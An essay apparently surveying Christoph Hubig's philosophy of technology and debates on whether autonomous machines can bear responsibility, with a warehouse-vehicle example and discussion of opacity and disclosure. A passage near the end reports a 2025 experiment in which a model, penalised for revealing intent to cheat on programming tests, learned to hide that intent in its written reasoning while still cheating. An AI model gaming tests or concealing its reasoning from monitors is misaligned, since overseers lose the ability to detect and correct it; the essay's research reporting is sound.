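# Christoph Hubig on distributing responsibility when autonomous systems act

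## Who Hubig is and what he means by responsibility

Christoph Hubig is a German philosopher of technology and professor emeritus at the Technical University of Darmstadt. He holds that people can give machines tasks and some freedom to decide, but that moral responsibility stays with the people and institutions that delegate. He qualified as a professor at the Technical University of Berlin in 1982 and was working in Stuttgart when he published the first two volumes of his main work, *Die Kunst des Möglichen* (The art of the possible). *Die Kunst des Möglichen I* (2006) treats technology as a medium, *Die Kunst des Möglichen II* (2007) sets out an ethics of technology, and a third volume (2015) deals with the power of technology. (Translations from the German are my own.) Hubig has also worked with engineers on their professional ethics. His list of publications, *Veröffentlichungen* (2024),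 includes a volume he edited in 2000 for the VDI, the association of German engineers, on how engineers might codify their responsibility. The VDI adopted such a code in 2002, and the European engineers' federation FEANI adopted it in 2007.

Hubig gives the most compact version of his argument about autonomous machines in the chapter "Haben autonome Maschinen Verantwortung?" (Do autonomous machines have responsibility?), published in *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* (2019), edited by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić. The machines he considers are self-driving cars, factory and care robots, military drones and systems that plan production. The chapter draws on two of his earlier ideas, one about technology and one about institutions.

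### Technology as a medium

Hubig thinks that the usual view of technology as a stock of means, such as hammers and lorries, misses what is peculiar to a technical civilisation. Some animals use tools, and so did hunters and gatherers, who relied largely on what chance offered. Since the Neolithic Revolution, people have built systems, for irrigation or defence for example, that protect an activity against disturbance and make its success repeatable. People can plan only once they have such systems, which let them shape the range of results they can expect as well as the single result.

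In this view, technology is a medium. Air is a natural medium that makes speech between people possible and also limits it. A technical medium also opens and closes possibilities, but people have built it. The same object can be both a means and a medium. A house is a means of keeping out the weather, and it is also a space in which some ways of living are possible and others are not. Hubig illustrates this in 2006 with a car and a CD player. Each is a finished device, but it holds only a set of possible journeys or sounds until someone supplies energy and operates the controls.

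People seldom notice a medium while everything goes to plan. They notice it when something fails or has a side effect, and from the surprise they infer something about the arrangement that made it possible. Hubig adds that this inference is fallible because it can rely only on rules drawn from earlier surprises.

Hubig argues that general ethics is enough for a single use of a tool. The ethics of technology has its own subject, the design of systems, because designers settle much of what other people will later be able to do. For example, a driver is responsible for running a red light, but drivers did not decide that the town would have no railway.

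### Institutions and the limits of the individual

Hubig's 1993 chapter on technology assessment, *Technikbewertung auf der Basis einer Institutionenethik*, draws a conclusion about responsibility from the fact that one person can hardly ever design such a system alone.

Hubig begins with the consequences of technology, which are only possibilities when a decision is made. Some are uncertain because data are missing, as with the causes of forest dieback or the chance of an accident. Statistics and fault analysis help in these cases. Others are uncertain because experts disagree about what would count as evidence, or cannot survey the field in which effects may appear, for instance when an experiment moves from the laboratory to open land. Simulation does not remove this difficulty, because someone must first choose its parameters, which are also disputed. In the most radical case, an intervention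 changes what can happen at all. Hubig's examples are interference with the evolution of species and, as early as 1993, self-learning AI systems, which he described as neither machines in the classical sense nor subjects with a command of rules.

Hubig holds that responsibility in the narrower sense presupposes that an individual knows the consequences and can shape them. But an engineer, a manager or a customer performs one part of a process, and its effects combine with those of many other people's acts. None of them knows enough to connect their own part with the distant result.

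Institutions and organisations nevertheless control these possibilities. Institutions, which Hubig sees as the bearers of shared values, use rewards and sanctions to influence which purposes people can choose. Organisations provide or withhold the means, such as research centres, test sites and production lines. He concludes that institutions and organisations are primarily responsible for shaping what is possible. In his view, individuals remain responsible for what they do within those limits, and they should often pursue their aims indirectly, by changing the institutions.

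Hubig uses a boycott of tropical timber as an example of why the detour matters. Citing the German Federal Environment Agency, he reports that uncoordinated consumer boycotts led to more felling, because falling demand lowered the world price and sellers had to sell larger quantities. Only an organised boycott with sanctions against the remaining buyers could do what the consumers intended. The example depends on sellers selling more timber when the price falls, which they need not do in every market, so it illustrates the argument more than it proves it.

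Hubig also considers evidence against his own view. Germany already had more than 2,000 laws, regulations and guidelines on the environment alone, and purchasing decisions accounted for 68 per cent of gross national product. These figures would suggest appealing to buyers rather than institutions. Hubig replies that buyers still lack the knowledge that responsibility requires.

A more serious worry is that people will hide behind anonymous institutions. Hubig replies that institutions are real only as "as-if subjects", represented by normative texts and natural persons, and that those persons can be criticized and face demands. A second objection is that an institution has no will and cannot literally answer for anything. Hubig replies that people already attack, defend and condemn institutions in moral language, and that institutions act on plans and preferences. The first reply is stronger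 because a representative can actually be made to give reasons, whereas the way people talk shows only that they treat institutions as responsible, not that they are right to do so.

Institutions that carry this responsibility need standards for it, and Hubig proposes two. Option values require that a decision keep later alternatives open. Legacy values protect the traditions and social ties through which people acquire an identity. When the two conflict, Hubig gives legacy values priority. He argues that people need a settled identity to choose among options, however many they have, and that once they have one they can create new options when needed.

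By 2007 Hubig had worked out in more detail how persons and institutions act together. A representative who signs a contract acts as an organ of the institution, and the signature counts as the institution's own act. A police officer or a safety officer fills a role the institution has defined, with some freedom to fill it well or badly. Engineers in a company share responsibility for the joint result and for the company decisions they take part in. The philosophers Hans Lenk and Matthias Maring objected that this account covers only individuals in their roles and leaves out the responsibility of the corporation itself. Hubig replied that one can identify a corporation's plan of action even when different people carry it out in different ways, and can therefore treat the corporation as the subject of that plan.

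In the BART case, named after the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system, engineers lost their jobs after correctly warning of safety defects. If a code only requires courage, engineers like these are left as lone heroes or victims. Hubig reports that it became clear during the 1970s that codes also had to protect engineers who speak up and provide bodies to which they could appeal. The VDI acknowledges an institutional responsibility in its 2002 code and relates it to engineers' responsibility in their roles.

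### The responsibility gap

Learning machines make it harder to meet the two conditions that Hubig named in 1993, knowing the consequences and being able to shape them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias built on this problem in his 2004 paper "The responsibility gap". He argued that we can fairly hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets these conditions. The manufacturer is responsible for design defects, and an operator who ignores the instructions is responsible for the misuse.

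A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters in use. The manufacturer did not write the rule that the machine later follows, and the operator may have no way of discovering it. Even if both have been careful, they lack control and foresight, because the machine is useful to the extent that it can go beyond what they specified. Blaming either of them then seems unfair. The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of ascribing responsibility cannot close.

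The size of the responsibility gap depends largely on how specific foresight must be. A manufacturer who cannot predict a particular collision may still know that a machine of this type will sometimes act unpredictably, and may choose to sell it anyway. The gap shrinks if this general foresight is enough for responsibility, but remains if the manufacturer must have been able to foresee something close to the actual harm.

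Hubig's 2019 chapter deals with the problem of the "responsibility gap", though it does not use the term or cite Matthias. He thought that large technical systems had overtaxed individuals long before machines could learn, and that the remedy lay with institutions. He also did not rule out doing without a technology. In 1993 he warned that complex computer monitoring makes people delegate more and more responsibility to technical systems, while the growing programs become more prone to error. He wrote that once only computers can check computers, people should consider alternatives to the whole system.

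### Responsibility as something people ascribe

The 2019 chapter starts from the claim that responsibility is something we ascribe to ourselves or others ascribe to us, not an observable property. An investigator who takes apart a crashed car can find a worn brake or a faulty sensor, but not responsibility. People assign responsibility after the crash, or have already assigned it by contract, office or law.

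Hubig first criticises careless talk about responsibility. People say that digitalisation is "responsible" for social change, that electric cars are "responsible" for the loss of tens of thousands of jobs in gearbox production, or that autonomous systems are "responsible" for the factory without workers. Such sentences present an influence as a culprit. He thinks they are of no use until someone has uncovered the relations behind them: whose interests prevailed, who opened or closed which possibilities, and who made the decisions. His older idea of technology as a medium applies here, because a decision that closes off a possibility can matter as much as the act that directly causes a harm.

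An ascription of responsibility can still be well or badly founded. Hubig distinguishes seven questions for examining one. Most of the possible answers below are his. The examples come from a single invented case, in which a driverless vehicle runs into a worker in a warehouse.

1. Who is responsible? It may be an individual, a person in a role with duties and powers, an organisation, or a human and a machine acting together. Hubig also lists the "electronic person", a proposed legal construct that would let people sue a machine and recover damages from a fund. In the warehouse it might be the supervisor whose job was to monitor the vehicle.
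2. For what? The object can be a single act and its effects, the delegation of a role, the protection of some good, or the conditions under which a system learns. Someone may answer for the collision, and someone else for training the vehicle only on workers who stand upright.
3. In which domain? Responsibility can be moral, legal, economic or political. Political responsibility does not require personal fault: a minister may have to resign over a series of such accidents without having done anything wrong.
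4. By what standards? Hubig separates principles that a person accepts in a given context from norms that one can justify to others, and both from law and technical rules. These can conflict. The vehicle may comply with every technical rule and still offer less protection than the workers could reasonably demand.
5. Before whom? The authority may be one's own conscience, the people affected, a court or a supervisory body. The supervisor may owe the injured worker an explanation and the labour inspectorate a report.
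6. For what time? Looking back, the company may have to pay compensation. Looking ahead, it has to take precautions against the next collision.
7. Over what area? A collision in one aisle is a local event. A software update that alters the braking of every vehicle of the same type has effects in many places, where they mix with other causes and become harder to apportion.

Hubig insists that these seven questions are not seven kinds of responsibility, because no single answer yet amounts to a responsibility. Calling the manufacturer "legally responsible", for example, leaves open for what, under which rule and before which court. He compares the questions to places on a map, and a particular kind of responsibility comes about only when someone connects them. The same manufacturer can therefore bear different kinds of responsibility, depending on the other answers. If it must answer in law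 for the worker's injury, under the rules on product liability, before a civil court, for a past event at one site, this is a case of liability. If it must answer morally for the way it trains its vehicles, to everyone who will work near them, for the years ahead and at every site, this is a duty of precaution.

In terms of Hubig's seven questions, Matthias's gap concerns a maker or an operator, a particular thing that a machine has done, and a judgement after the event. Even where nobody meets the conditions for that judgement, somebody may still have to answer for the decision to use the machine or for the precautions taken next. An injured worker may reasonably find this unsatisfying, since an answer about future precautions does not settle who is to blame for the injury. The seven questions also leave open which candidates qualify. Hubig lists human-machine hybrids and the electronic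 person as possible answers to "who?", but he still needs criteria to determine whether either is a responsible subject.

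## Whether a machine can bear responsibility

Hubig thinks that a machine cannot bear responsibility in the full sense. His argument, in the chapter he wrote for the volume edited by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, has five steps:

1. A subject is fully responsible only if it meets certain criteria through its own capacities.
2. To meet them, it must do more than follow rules. It must accept rules as valid and answer for accepting them.
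3. Nobody can do this without also accepting themselves as the one who answers. Hubig calls this self-consciousness.
4. An AI system can represent the world and, to some extent, itself, but it cannot have self-consciousness in this sense.
5. An AI system therefore cannot be fully responsible, although people can treat it as if it were.

The fourth step is the hardest to defend.

### The five criteria

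Hubig starts from common intuitions about when a person is responsible. The person acts under rules that they have set themselves or accepted (autonomy), which requires freedom from outside determination and a choice between alternatives. They have intentional states, meaning that they are conscious of things as desirable or dangerous, or as something to change or put up with. They cause the act. They control it while it is under way and can correct it, abandon it or switch to an alternative. Finally, they can justify the act when asked why they did it, both by explaining how it served their purposes and by defending those purposes.

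Causal authorship can be hard to assign. Suppose the driverless vehicle in the warehouse hits a worker because of a weak sensor, but the weakness mattered only because somebody had switched off the lights in the aisle. Most people would call the sensor the cause and the darkness a mere condition, even though the collision would not have happened with the lights on. An engineer would settle such a case by repeating the event with one factor removed, but Hubig points out that people often cannot do this in social life.

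The criterion of control requires a responsible agent to keep learning and reconsidering while it acts, rather than only carry out what it learned beforehand. A machine that learns in use might partly meet this criterion. Hubig argues mainly from autonomy and justification, and does not go through the five criteria one by one to show where machines fail.

Someone who meets all five criteria through their own capacities has strong responsibility. Hubig denies that machines, or combinations of people and machines, can have it. A system has weak responsibility when people steer part of its decisions from outside and delegate responsibility only for what the system is left free to decide. Those people remain responsible for delegating. A system has as-if responsibility when it behaves as a moral agent would and people treat it as responsible, for example to settle liability. Hubig thinks that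 outwardly resembling a moral agent cannot justify attributing more than as-if responsibility to a system.

A system with "weak responsibility" has a task and some discretion, but blaming it would make no sense. The term is awkward, because Hubig later concludes that AI systems lack the basic precondition for any responsibility that is not simulated.

### Three types of autonomy

Engineers call many machines autonomous, so Hubig specifies which kind of autonomy matters here. A system has operative autonomy if it can choose the means to purposes that others have set. Cruise control lacks even this, because it holds the driver's chosen speed by a fixed rule. A more advanced driving system has operative autonomy if it adapts steering, braking and speed to the road and to the driver's alertness, or selects a route. Hubig adds that such systems, unlike automata, do not work deterministically.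 This is true only in the sense that designers do not fix every response in advance, since a trained system may still give the same output whenever it receives the same input.

A system with strategic autonomy can also choose and rank purposes under general goals that others have set. Hubig's example is a system that runs a whole factory. It accounts for late deliveries of parts, machines about to fail and the limits of what workers can bear, and weighs short-term gains against the plant's longer-term future. It can then decide which order to complete first, how much effort each deserves and when to give one up.

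There is no sharp boundary between operative and strategic autonomy, and people can decide how far they want to intervene in either. Those who delegate the planning must still justify which features of a situation the system treats as relevant and how much weight it gives them. They must also justify their own values, taking into account the values of the people affected. The factory system can trade off a rush order against strain on the workers, but it does not determine whether strain should be traded off at all.

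Bearing responsibility requires moral autonomy, the freedom to accept or reject the principles and goals themselves. Hubig holds that nobody can delegate or simulate this freedom.

### Recognising and acknowledging a rule

Hubig distinguishes recognising a rule (*Erkennen*) from acknowledging it (*Anerkennen*). A system recognises a rule if it detects the rule, registers how far it is being followed and reacts. The warehouse vehicle can do this with a speed limit near workers. Acknowledging the limit means accepting it as valid and answering for that acceptance. A supervisor who acknowledges it can say why it should hold, and can be criticised for enforcing it or for letting it lapse.

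This difference explains why Hubig thinks delegation stops here. When designers build a speed limit into a vehicle, they have already judged that the limit is right. The vehicle carries out their judgement without making its own. Hubig adds that people who acknowledge a principle must also acknowledge themselves as the ones who do so. They stand up for their values as their own, and together these values make up a person responsible for the direction of their life.

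### Consciousness without self-consciousness

Hubig grants AI systems, like higher animals, an elementary consciousness. By this he means turning input from senses or sensors into representations, for instance by identifying a shape as an obstacle to avoid. His definition concerns what a system does, and it does not require the system to feel anything.

Systems acquire this ability through training. In supervised learning, people label the data and the system learns which features go with which label. In unsupervised learning, the system finds patterns in unlabelled data and groups the data itself. In reinforcement learning, it searches for the strategy that earns the most reward across many circumstances. The resulting representations last beyond the situation in which they arose, so the system can store them and use them to plan.

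A system can also represent itself, including what it knows, how it tends to act and what it cannot do. Hubig argues that such a self-model is never complete. It leaves something out if it omits the act of representing, but including that act turns it into one of the things represented, so it is no longer the act that represents them. The argument must concern the act of representing while it is going on, not how the system is built, because a computer program can print its own full source code.

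By self-consciousness, Hubig means awareness of oneself as the subject who does the representing. No one can picture this subject, because every picture presupposes it. A person can only decide to be such a subject, and does so by accepting responsibility for the rules and goals they acknowledge. They can also refuse by saying "That wasn't me!" and pointing to outside influences.

Upbringing, the brain and habits of consumption all shape what people do, but Hubig does not think they remove the choice. Once people identify an influence, they have to take a position on it. They can approve of it and go along with it, or reject it and try to change it, though they may not succeed. Hubig had already connected this thought with Kierkegaard in *Die Kunst des Möglichen III*: we always stand in some relation to whatever determines us, and this relation is our relation to ourselves.

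Hubig then states that nobody can implement this self-consciousness in an AI system, but his reason is less clear than his conclusion. He has granted that a system can represent its own dispositions. If people necessarily take a position on an influence once they have identified it, he needs to explain why a system that identifies its own dispositions does not. He could reply that the system only represents and reacts, but this assumes the difference he needs to establish.

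### Objections

Human self-models are incomplete too. People misjudge their motives, and Hubig's logical argument applies to any mind that represents itself, so incompleteness cannot distinguish people from machines. Hubig can accept this, because he presents incompleteness as a limit on self-models in general. He uses it to show that nobody finds the responsible self by collecting more information about themselves. He thinks people differ from machines because they can take a stand where information runs out. This answers the objection, but his argument then depends on his claim that machines cannot take a stand.

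Another objection starts from Hubig's own view that people ascribe responsibility. If so, why should they not ascribe it to machines? Andreas Matthias, who described the responsibility gap, wanted to do this. As Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin report in *Philosophische Überlegungen zur Verantwortung von KI* (2020), he proposed changing the law so that certain learning machines could be liable under civil and criminal law. He named five conditions for responsibility and thought that even a chess program met the three main ones:

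- It has intentions, because people can best predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win.
- It responds to reasons, because it makes the moves that good reasons support.
- It has second-order desires, meaning desires about its own desires, because it chooses between whole sequences of moves as well as between single moves.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin reject all three claims. They point out that people also say a thermostat "notices" the temperature without meaning it literally. The chess program's reasons come from its makers and trainers, whereas a responsible agent must make reasons its own by weighing them. Their reply about second-order desires is the most useful for understanding Hubig. In the work of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, from whom Matthias took the idea, having a second-order desire means judging another of one's own desires. An addict, for example, may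 want a drug but also want not to act on that desire. A chess program selecting a sequence of moves is only choosing a means of winning. In Hubig's terms, Matthias has mistaken strategic autonomy for moral autonomy.

The more general reply is that an ascription can be mistaken. People could agree to call a machine responsible, but it still could not justify anything. This reply is harder for Hubig to defend because he holds institutions responsible, although they have no self-consciousness either. He again answers that their representatives can give reasons. If a machine has representatives, they are the people and companies that build and operate it, so they are the ones who have to give reasons. This is a good argument against letting a machine bear responsibility in their place. It still allows as-if responsibility where that serves a practical purpose, such as compensation.

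The third objection concerns Hubig's prediction that an AI system cannot declare that it had the opportunity to acquire a skill and did not want to. He allows that it may report that it cannot answer because it lacks information or has not finished learning, but he says it cannot make the other declaration because it does not acknowledge the principles behind the demand. A present-day language model can produce this statement, if only because a user can ask for it. Chatbots also refuse requests and give a principle as the reason. Hubig's claim is therefore false if it is about which sentences a machine can produce.

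His best reply is that producing the sentence is different from acknowledging the principle. The sentence would also often be untrue. Developers choose a model's training data and objectives, so a model that "declined to learn" something usually never had the opportunity. A refusal during a conversation is a harder case, because the system could have produced a different answer. But the refusal may only reproduce a pattern that developers trained into the system, and the principle may be theirs.

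But people also learn their principles from others, often along with the words for defending them. We judge whether they mean what they say by whether they later keep to the principle when it is inconvenient, apply it to cases that nobody prepared them for, and accept criticism when they break it. We could judge a machine in the same way. If a chatbot drops its principle as soon as a user rewords the request, that is good evidence that it never acknowledged the principle. If a system passed these tests over a long period, Hubig would have to reconsider or hold that no behaviour could ever count as evidence. He could hold the second view consistently, but then his example of what machines cannot declare would no longer support his conclusion.

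### Other routes to the same conclusion

In a paper for the Bavarian research institute bidt, Klaus Staudacher and Julian Nida-Rümelin agree with Hubig that present machines are not responsible, but their argument starts from reasons. If a bus brakes hard and a passenger falls onto someone and injures them, it is enough to explain the forces involved, but if the passenger falls on purpose, we expect her to justify it. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin conclude that we are responsible for exactly the things we have reasons for, including our beliefs and some of our emotional attitudes. Responsibility, on their account, requires the ability to weigh reasons and the freedom to follow the better ones.

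It also requires what they call strong autonomy, the ability to set one's own goals. Their example is Georg, a nurse who becomes dissatisfied with the health system and decides to retrain as a gardener. A care robot might learn gardening if someone reprogrammed it, but it would not set itself that goal. Weak autonomy, choosing means to goals set by others, is close to Hubig's operative autonomy. They warn against inferring autonomy from unpredictability. Long-standing partners are autonomous even though they can often predict each other, and Vesuvius is not autonomous even though nobody can predict exactly when it will next erupt.

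According to Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin, anyone who objects that people are only more complicated robots who imagine they are free must show that our view of ourselves is wrong. If someone did show this, it would mean that people are not responsible either, which would not make machines responsible.

Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin hold that reasons are objective. An injured person by the road gives a passer-by a reason to help, whatever the passer-by wants or believes. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin think machines fall short because they cannot weigh such reasons, whereas Hubig thinks they fall short because they cannot commit themselves to a principle. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin therefore can, and expressly do, leave open that a machine might weigh reasons in the distant future. Hubig rules out machine self-consciousness altogether, which is a stronger claim and needs a stronger argument than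 he gives.

Nida-Rümelin had taken a similar position in a talk to the German Ethics Council, published in the council's *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017). A learner driver makes many separate decisions to turn right, while an experienced driver makes one and does the rest automatically. The experienced driver is more responsible for the turn because she has more control over it. Nida-Rümelin sees robots as instruments that extend this automatic part of human action. Makers and users therefore remain responsible, and the machine need not be a third bearer of responsibility. The comparison works best where a robot does what its user intends, and is less convincing for a learning system that the user cannot control.

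Hubig also argued against treating a machine as a person just because it behaves like one. If we did so consistently, we could no longer switch it off or use it merely as a tool. That consequence would be hard to accept, but it does not show that the view is false.

Both the talk and the paper appeal to mathematical logic, but this argument weakens the case against machine responsibility. Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin write that no algorithm can prove all the logical truths of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and infer that weighing reasons cannot be purely mechanical. The premise is wrong as stated, because Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a mechanical procedure can eventually prove each of these truths. Alonzo Church did show that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is a logical truth. But even this result would separate people from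 machines only if people could do what no algorithm can, and nobody has shown that they can.

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn gives machines a larger moral role. In *Roboterethik* (2019), she describes them as moral agents in a limited sense, to which people can delegate decisions. One of her examples is a prototype robot vacuum cleaner that spares insects and has an optional "kill button" for spiders. A care system has to make harder decisions, such as how insistently to remind someone to take their medicine, and she wants it to balance health against self-determination according to the user's own values. In Hubig's terms, this is at most strategic autonomy, because the user supplies the values.

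Misselhorn argues that machines are not responsible because responsibility requires free will, causality, intention and knowledge, and machines do not meet all four conditions. She also says they lack consciousness, whereas Hubig denies them only self-consciousness. Her premises are closer than Hubig's to common ideas of responsibility, but she treats it as undisputed that machines do not meet the conditions, although Matthias had disputed it. She also disagrees with Nida-Rümelin's view that people remain fully responsible when they use autonomous machines, because she thinks that using such machines can open a responsibility gap.

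## Why opaque systems make responsibility hard to trace

If machines cannot bear responsibility, someone harmed by a machine must look for the people who do. Learning systems make this difficult because their behaviour develops from many influences that nobody can fully reconstruct. Hubig explains the difficulty by distinguishing interaction from co-action.

### Interaction and co-action

In his chapter for the volume edited by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, Hubig does not object in general to saying that people interact with robots, but he thinks this usage hides something that a narrower sociological concept brings out. In the narrower sense, people interact when each acts on expectations about what the other expects. A worker crossing a warehouse aisle may assume that an approaching forklift driver expects her to wait. If she is unsure, she can catch his eye, raise a hand or ask him. Hubig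 applies the same idea to a machine's users and developers, who never meet. Users form expectations about what the developers had in mind, developers form expectations about the users, and ideally they keep comparing these expectations by communicating.

In co-action, people and systems produce an effect together without this comparison. Suppose the driverless vehicle from the warehouse example has recorded for months that workers step aside when it approaches, and now brakes later as a result. A new worker stands still because she assumes that it will stop for her. Her expectation comes from what people have told her about safe machines, while the vehicle's prediction comes from statistics about other workers. She cannot find out that the two do not match.

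In Hubig's account, such a mismatch arises as the system tracks what users do and reduces them to stereotypes and profiles based on their habits. From these patterns it forms dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways. It may also take in patterns from the World Wide Web that are unrelated to its users. Users cannot see how a disposition formed, and for the most part developers cannot either.

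Opacity also prevents users from inferring what a system's developers intended. If an ordinary machine has a guard in an awkward place, its user can guess what the designer was worried about, but a learning system's behaviour depends on too many influences for users to make that kind of inference.

Hubig uses the term "hybrid actor" for a person and a system that produce effects together. He refers to the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, who described in 2002 how social action can be spread across human behaviour and technical artefacts. In their account, agency comes in degrees. Something has a little agency if it makes a difference, more if it could have behaved otherwise, and most if people can explain its behaviour by intentions. We can therefore reasonably say that a pilot and an autopilot fly a plane together, but this does not settle who is responsible for the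 flight.

People are opaque too. A nurse cannot see how a surgeon acquired his habits, but she can ask him what he is about to do, object to it and demand reasons afterwards. The important difference is therefore whether people can check and correct each other's expectations, rather than whether they can see how these arose.

Hubig wrote in 2019 that communication of this kind with intelligent systems was not in sight. This is now only partly true. A current language model can ask what a user wants and state what it is going to do, and the user can correct it. Such a conversation can clear up a misunderstanding about the task, but it does not show how the system acquired its dispositions or whether its account of them is accurate. The developers also still take no part in it. Co-action is now better understood as a matter of degree.

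### Where co-action breaks down

Hubig uses a cuddly robot for people with dementia to show how co-action can go well. If the robot's dispositions serve the same function as the patient's expectations, for instance because it responds to stroking as the patient hopes, the two at least simulate a successful interaction. The patient may be unable to say whether this is so, so relatives and carers have to judge.

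Autonomous systems can misjudge people who change their minds in ways that no sensor can register, such as by reconsidering their values, giving up a purpose or trying to trick the system. Hubig imagines self-driving cars that minimise injuries when a collision is unavoidable. Such a car would tend to steer towards the better protected of two vehicles, because the people inside that vehicle are more likely to survive. Drivers would then have a reason to choose poorly protected cars. People in a full car might also feel free to break traffic rules, since other cars would be more likely to spare them.

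This example does not quite fit the account of opacity. Drivers can exploit the collision rule only if they know or can guess it, so the car is transparent to them, while their intentions are hidden from the car. Publishing a safety rule can also help people abuse it, a drawback of disclosure that Hubig does not discuss.

His third example is the military drone. People who want to get rid of their own responsibility can assign too much of the decision to the system, letting it identify possible combatants and accepting a certain rate of error in telling civilians from soldiers. Here opacity serves as an excuse. Even if nobody can explain why the drone classified a particular person as a combatant, investigators can still look for the people who decided to rely on its classification and accepted the error rate.

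Hubig sees a deeper mismatch between people and systems behind such cases. People's actions are shaped by joy, regret and remorse, feelings that depend on their values. A system has only the quantitative, statistical experience from its training. People also acquire their habits in a society where they have to justify themselves to others, whereas a system adapts its patterns individually. A system may therefore predict people well for a long time, then fail when they begin to question what they have been doing.

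### What Hubig takes from Latour and what he rejects

Once people and machines have shaped each other, it is hard to say what each contributed. Hubig draws here on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, whose actor-network theory describes people, devices and natural things as actors that change one another. One of Latour's examples is a hotel key with a heavy weight attached. Guests hand it in at the desk partly because the manager wants them to and partly because it is a nuisance to carry.

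Latour proposes that we stop speaking of the human, the technical and the natural as separate realms, and speak instead of intentional, technical and natural fragments, which develop only through their relations to one another. Hubig accepts much of this. People form their intentions under the influence of the technology around them. Technical components remain dead material until someone includes them in an activity. What counts as nature depends partly on the models and instruments people use to study it.

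In the warehouse, the supervisor may have started to demand faster deliveries only after the vehicle made them possible. The vehicle brakes late because of how workers used to move, and the wet floor matters because of someone's choice of tyres. Hubig concludes that we cannot simply attribute an effect, or part of one, to human intention, delegated technical responsibility or nature. Each point in the network contains a mixture of all three, and looking inside it reveals a further network. People have to ignore most of this to act at all. Latour calls this "blackboxing", and Hubig thinks people often do the same when they talk about "responsibility" in everyday life.

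Hubig rejects Latour's principle of symmetry, which holds that an observer should describe human and non-human actors in the same terms. The philosopher Suzana Alpsancar compares the two thinkers in a chapter of *Unterwachen und Schlafen*, edited by Andreas, Kasprowicz and Rieger (2018). She explains that Hubig thinks the principle stops applying where someone has to acknowledge a rule, which we expect of people but not of machines.

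In *Die Kunst des Möglichen III*, Hubig gives several reasons for keeping this difference. One is that Latour contradicts himself in the act of speaking. Latour describes actors as elements through which the world "articulates itself", but anyone who offers this description is doing the articulating. Hubig also asks why the mixed character of things should release us from judging some such articulations to be better than others. He adds that devices acquire their influence on people because people use them for technical aims.

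The contradiction shows that Latour needs a judging subject to defend his theory, though not that symmetrical description is a bad way of studying networks. Hubig's remark about Latour's politics is more telling. Latour wants a "parliament of things" in which people also speak as advocates for animals, computers or speed bumps, and wants society to decide jointly which new mixtures of people and things to produce. Hubig replies that an orderly procedure for joint decisions, guided by a shared value, is an institution in the classical sense. This brings Latour close to Hubig's own view that institutions should shape what is possible.

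Alpsancar argues that Hubig's ethics and Latour's method complement each other. A researcher using Latour's method to study self-driving cars might start with a manufacturer such as Daimler and list everything it tries to recruit, from ministries, insurers and suppliers to sensors, road signs and people willing to give up the steering wheel. The researcher would then follow which of them take on their roles and which change the project. Alpsancar thinks Hubig's ethics does not show how such chains gain the power to shape reality. Latour tells his students to describe how things happen and to avoid asking why, but a full description of how a rule came to apply does not show that anyone was right to adopt it. To trace responsibility, an investigator has to use the description to find the people involved and then ask them for their reasons.

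### What developers can disclose

Hubig's practical response to opacity is to demand transparency without compromise, but he is selective about what should be transparent. In a reply to the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald, Hubig, in *Kartierung der Problemfelder und ethischer Kompass* (2019), calls it naive to demand that "the" algorithms be made transparent. With machines that learn, he says, nobody can meet this demand. Taken together, the reply and the chapter name several things that developers can disclose:

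- **Sensors and inputs:** what the warehouse vehicle can detect, and what it cannot.
- **Learning strategies and system structure:** whether people labelled its data or it learned from rewards, and how its parts fit together.
- **Training conditions:** which workers, aisles and situations it encountered in training.
- **Results:** how often it brakes late, and in whose presence.

Inputs matter because somebody has selected them. Hubig objects to the popular term "digital twin" for a digital model of a person or thing, because real twins resemble each other in abilities and development, whereas the model contains only features that serve some purpose. In his example of predictive policing, if a profile marks certain people as dangerous, the police check them more often and therefore detect more offences among them, which seems to confirm the profile. An outsider could discover this loop by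 learning what data went in and where the police made their checks, without understanding the calculation in between.

When Hubig says that nobody can make the algorithms transparent, he must mean that nobody can make them understandable. Developers can publish every parameter of a model, and some do, but a list of billions of numbers does not explain why a system did something. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained models, have made some progress on this. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern inside a language model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Such results show that researchers can investigate parts of a model's internal workings, but they do not provide the complete account of how a disposition arose that Hubig thought impossible.

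Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misconduct, such as cheating on a programming task by passing the tests without solving the problem. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intention and went on cheating.

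The case supports Hubig in one respect. Anyone who had relied on the written reasoning would have thought that the model had improved, whereas the training conditions and the results together revealed the problem. Because the researchers had introduced the penalty themselves, they could trace this effect to it without fully understanding the model. But the case also exposes a weakness in Hubig's proposal. His list of information sources omits written reasoning, which training can make less reliable. Developers therefore have to disclose what they can see and also avoid training methods that teach a model to conceal what it does. Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning. Outsiders usually depend on developers to look for such effects and report them.

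Disclosure also has to reach users when they need it. Alpsancar reports that Hubig recommends "parallel communication" alongside a system's operation. Developers and users would discuss the system's limits and decide when users should be able to intervene. Users could also ask the system about its current state and how it arrived at a piece of information. This would restore some of the checking that co-action lacks. It would help most with systems that act before anyone asks them to, because their users may not realise a system is involved.

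### Whether a responsibility gap remains

Hubig holds that people who delegate a task remain responsible for delegating it, even when nobody can attribute a particular effect to one contributor. His account therefore allows for a limited responsibility gap, because perhaps nobody is responsible for the particular thing the system did.

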